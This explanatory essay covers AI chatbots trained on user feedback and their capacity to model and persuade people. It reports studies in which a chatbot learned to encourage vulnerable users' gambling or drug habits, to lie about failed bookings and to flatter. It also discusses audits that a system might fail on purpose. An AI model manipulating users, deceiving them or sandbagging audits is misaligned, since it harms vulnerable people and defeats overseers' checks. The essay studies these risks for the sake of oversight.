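Companies have trained chatbots in a similar way, using a predictor of users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a network to predict whether a reply would get a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the network's average score for replies to a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, so Meta could predict a new version's rate of hearts before releasing it.

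Meta then used the predictor to train the chatbot. In a live test, the version with the strongest weight on hearts got 28% more hearts. It was also less helpful and less safe by Meta's own measures, and training too hard for hearts led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People can notice those endings after reading a few replies, but a chatbot that behaved badly only with certain users would be much harder to catch.

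Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced a chatbot of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on the approval of simulated users, whose ratings came from other language models. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use, and the chatbot received notes on each user's background and character. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, while the others preferred sound advice.

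The trained chatbot encouraged vulnerable users' harmful habits and gave the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Like the contextual bandit, it singled people out, but it could also write new replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a blog post about the study, argues that the number of vulnerable users in the data may matter more than their share. If so, a chatbot on a large service could learn to target a very small minority of users.

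The chatbot didn't need to understand what made someone vulnerable. In a variation where half the users were vulnerable, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster from these notes than from notes that described vulnerable users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

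When the notes and opening messages contained no clue about whether a user was vulnerable, the chatbot had to work this out during the conversation. Under this condition, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

The harmful behavior transferred easily to related problems absent from training, and sometimes to quite different settings. A model trained to advise people on risky activities also lied about failed bookings when it acted as a ticket agent. Yet standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed little change in most of the trained models, and none in the therapy chatbot for which 2% of the training users were vulnerable. Those tests don't trigger the behavior because they contain no cues that the user is vulnerable.

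### What the simulated users leave open

Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbot on real users. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies, but a simulation can't show how many people would, or which replies they would reward. The chatbot may also have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Dezfouli and colleagues could rule this out because they tested their adversary on people.

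Real feedback is also much rarer. The simulator rated every reply, but in Meta's data only about one message in a thousand got a heart. If 2% of users are vulnerable and they react as often as everyone else, a million messages would produce about 1,000 hearts, only 20 of them from vulnerable users. A billion messages would produce 20,000 hearts from vulnerable users, so the size of the service matters a lot.

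There is some evidence that real users reward replies that may be bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The study measured only potential harm, and people who choose to give feedback may differ from those who don't.

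A case from 2025 suggests the same thing. After an April update made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update included several other changes, so the effect of the ratings alone is uncertain. Neither case shows a deployed chatbot learning to target a vulnerable minority.

### What current systems achieve with strangers

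*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. The comparison group talked with a chatbot about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Increase in agreement, in points |
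|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

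Any line based on transfer would class these AI systems as having a human model, because they wrote new arguments for people they had never met, without live trials of those arguments. But their advantage may have come more from writing quickly than from modeling each person. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the debaters' typical message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

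More claims might help because one of them is more likely to suit the listener. If each claim had a 3% chance of persuading a particular person, at least one of 37 claims would succeed 68% of the time, compared with 31% for 12 claims. A system could make up for a poor model of the listener by trying many arguments in one conversation, much as a bandit tries many messages. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as people taking a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

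The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The coached debaters made four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. The experiment couldn't show how much the AI's information about people contributed to its persuasiveness, because every system in it was a language model trained on vast amounts of human writing.

Feedback from participants would be a poor way to detect deception. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. A designer would have to check the claims independently.

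The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In a follow-up after about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking with strangers, so the results may not apply to people who would rather end the conversation or who already trust the persuader.

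### A rule against human models

The line could be used to ban systems that contain a human model. If the ban covered systems that predict reactions to new messages, any harmful message would have to come from a person or an untargeted process, and the system would need live trials to learn whether the message worked. Those trials would leave records and give designers time to notice. The ban would also cover Dezfouli and colleagues' method, in which a system practices on a network before meeting any people.

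But this rule would allow the betting site's contextual bandit, which targets people in financial trouble. It would also ban many useful or harmless systems, such as McFadden's forecast of train ridership and networks that predict which pictures people will remember. No general-purpose chatbot could comply, so the rule makes more sense for narrow systems, such as one that designs transistors.

An alternative is to allow human models but restrict how systems use them, for example by requiring every message to be checked before anyone sees it. Williams and colleagues tried a related safeguard, using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking instead.

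A check on messages works only if the checker recognizes manipulation. This problem led Garrabrant to favor excluding all human modeling. Exclusion still seems safer for a narrow system that can do its job without predicting people. A chatbot needs checks on its behavior instead, because a ban on human models would rule out chatbots altogether.

### A transfer test as an audit

An auditor could also use the line to check a company's claim that its system, such as one that designs transit networks, contains no human model. The auditor writes 200 new pairs of messages, describes a different stranger for each pair, and asks the system which message that person is more likely to act on. The auditor already has the answers from an experiment and has chosen messages that are equally popular overall, so knowing which messages people generally like wouldn't help the system.

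Guessing would get about 100 pairs right, give or take 7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a score of 130. If the answers weren't in the training data and no simple trick explains the score, the system has information about how different people react, whether or not its designers intended that. The company's claim is then false, though the result doesn't show that the system models minds or uses this information in its normal work.

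A score of 100 is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the system may have relevant information that the question doesn't bring out. Jung and An's language model, for example, was barely better than chance at choosing headlines until they trained it on clicks. Much of its later gain presumably came from new information, but some may have come from information it already had. A system that can hide its activity from overseers might also fail on purpose.

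The auditor may also test the wrong people. If the system can predict only the vulnerable 2% of the population, a random set of 200 pairs would include about four of them. If the system got those four right and guessed on the rest, it would score 102 on average, barely above the 100 expected from guessing alone. The auditor could test vulnerable people separately, but only if they knew which people the system could predict. Williams and colleagues' experiment with favorite colors shows that the relevant cue may look completely irrelevant.

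Suppose the auditor initially gives the system a 50% chance of having a human model. A system with one passes the test 60% of the time, and a system without one passes 1% of the time. A pass raises the probability to 98%, while a failure lowers it only to 29%. These numbers are invented, but a pass will shift the estimate much more than a failure whenever a system can easily have a human model and still fail.

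If the system failed, the auditor could learn more by giving it some of the experimental results and measuring how quickly it improved, as with Lena and the stranger. If it learned much faster than a comparable system with no previous data on people, that would suggest it already had useful information about them.

Even a system with no human model can manipulate people. A bandit will find the most effective misleading message on its list without any information about why it works. A company could also use a human model during development and then remove it. In Dezfouli and colleagues' key-pressing game, the adversary received no information about the player's responses, so an engineer could save one of its sequences and replay it to every new player. A program that replayed the sequence would fail any transfer test, because the network that helped produce it would be gone. An auditor would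 have to examine how the company developed the program to find out where the sequence came from.
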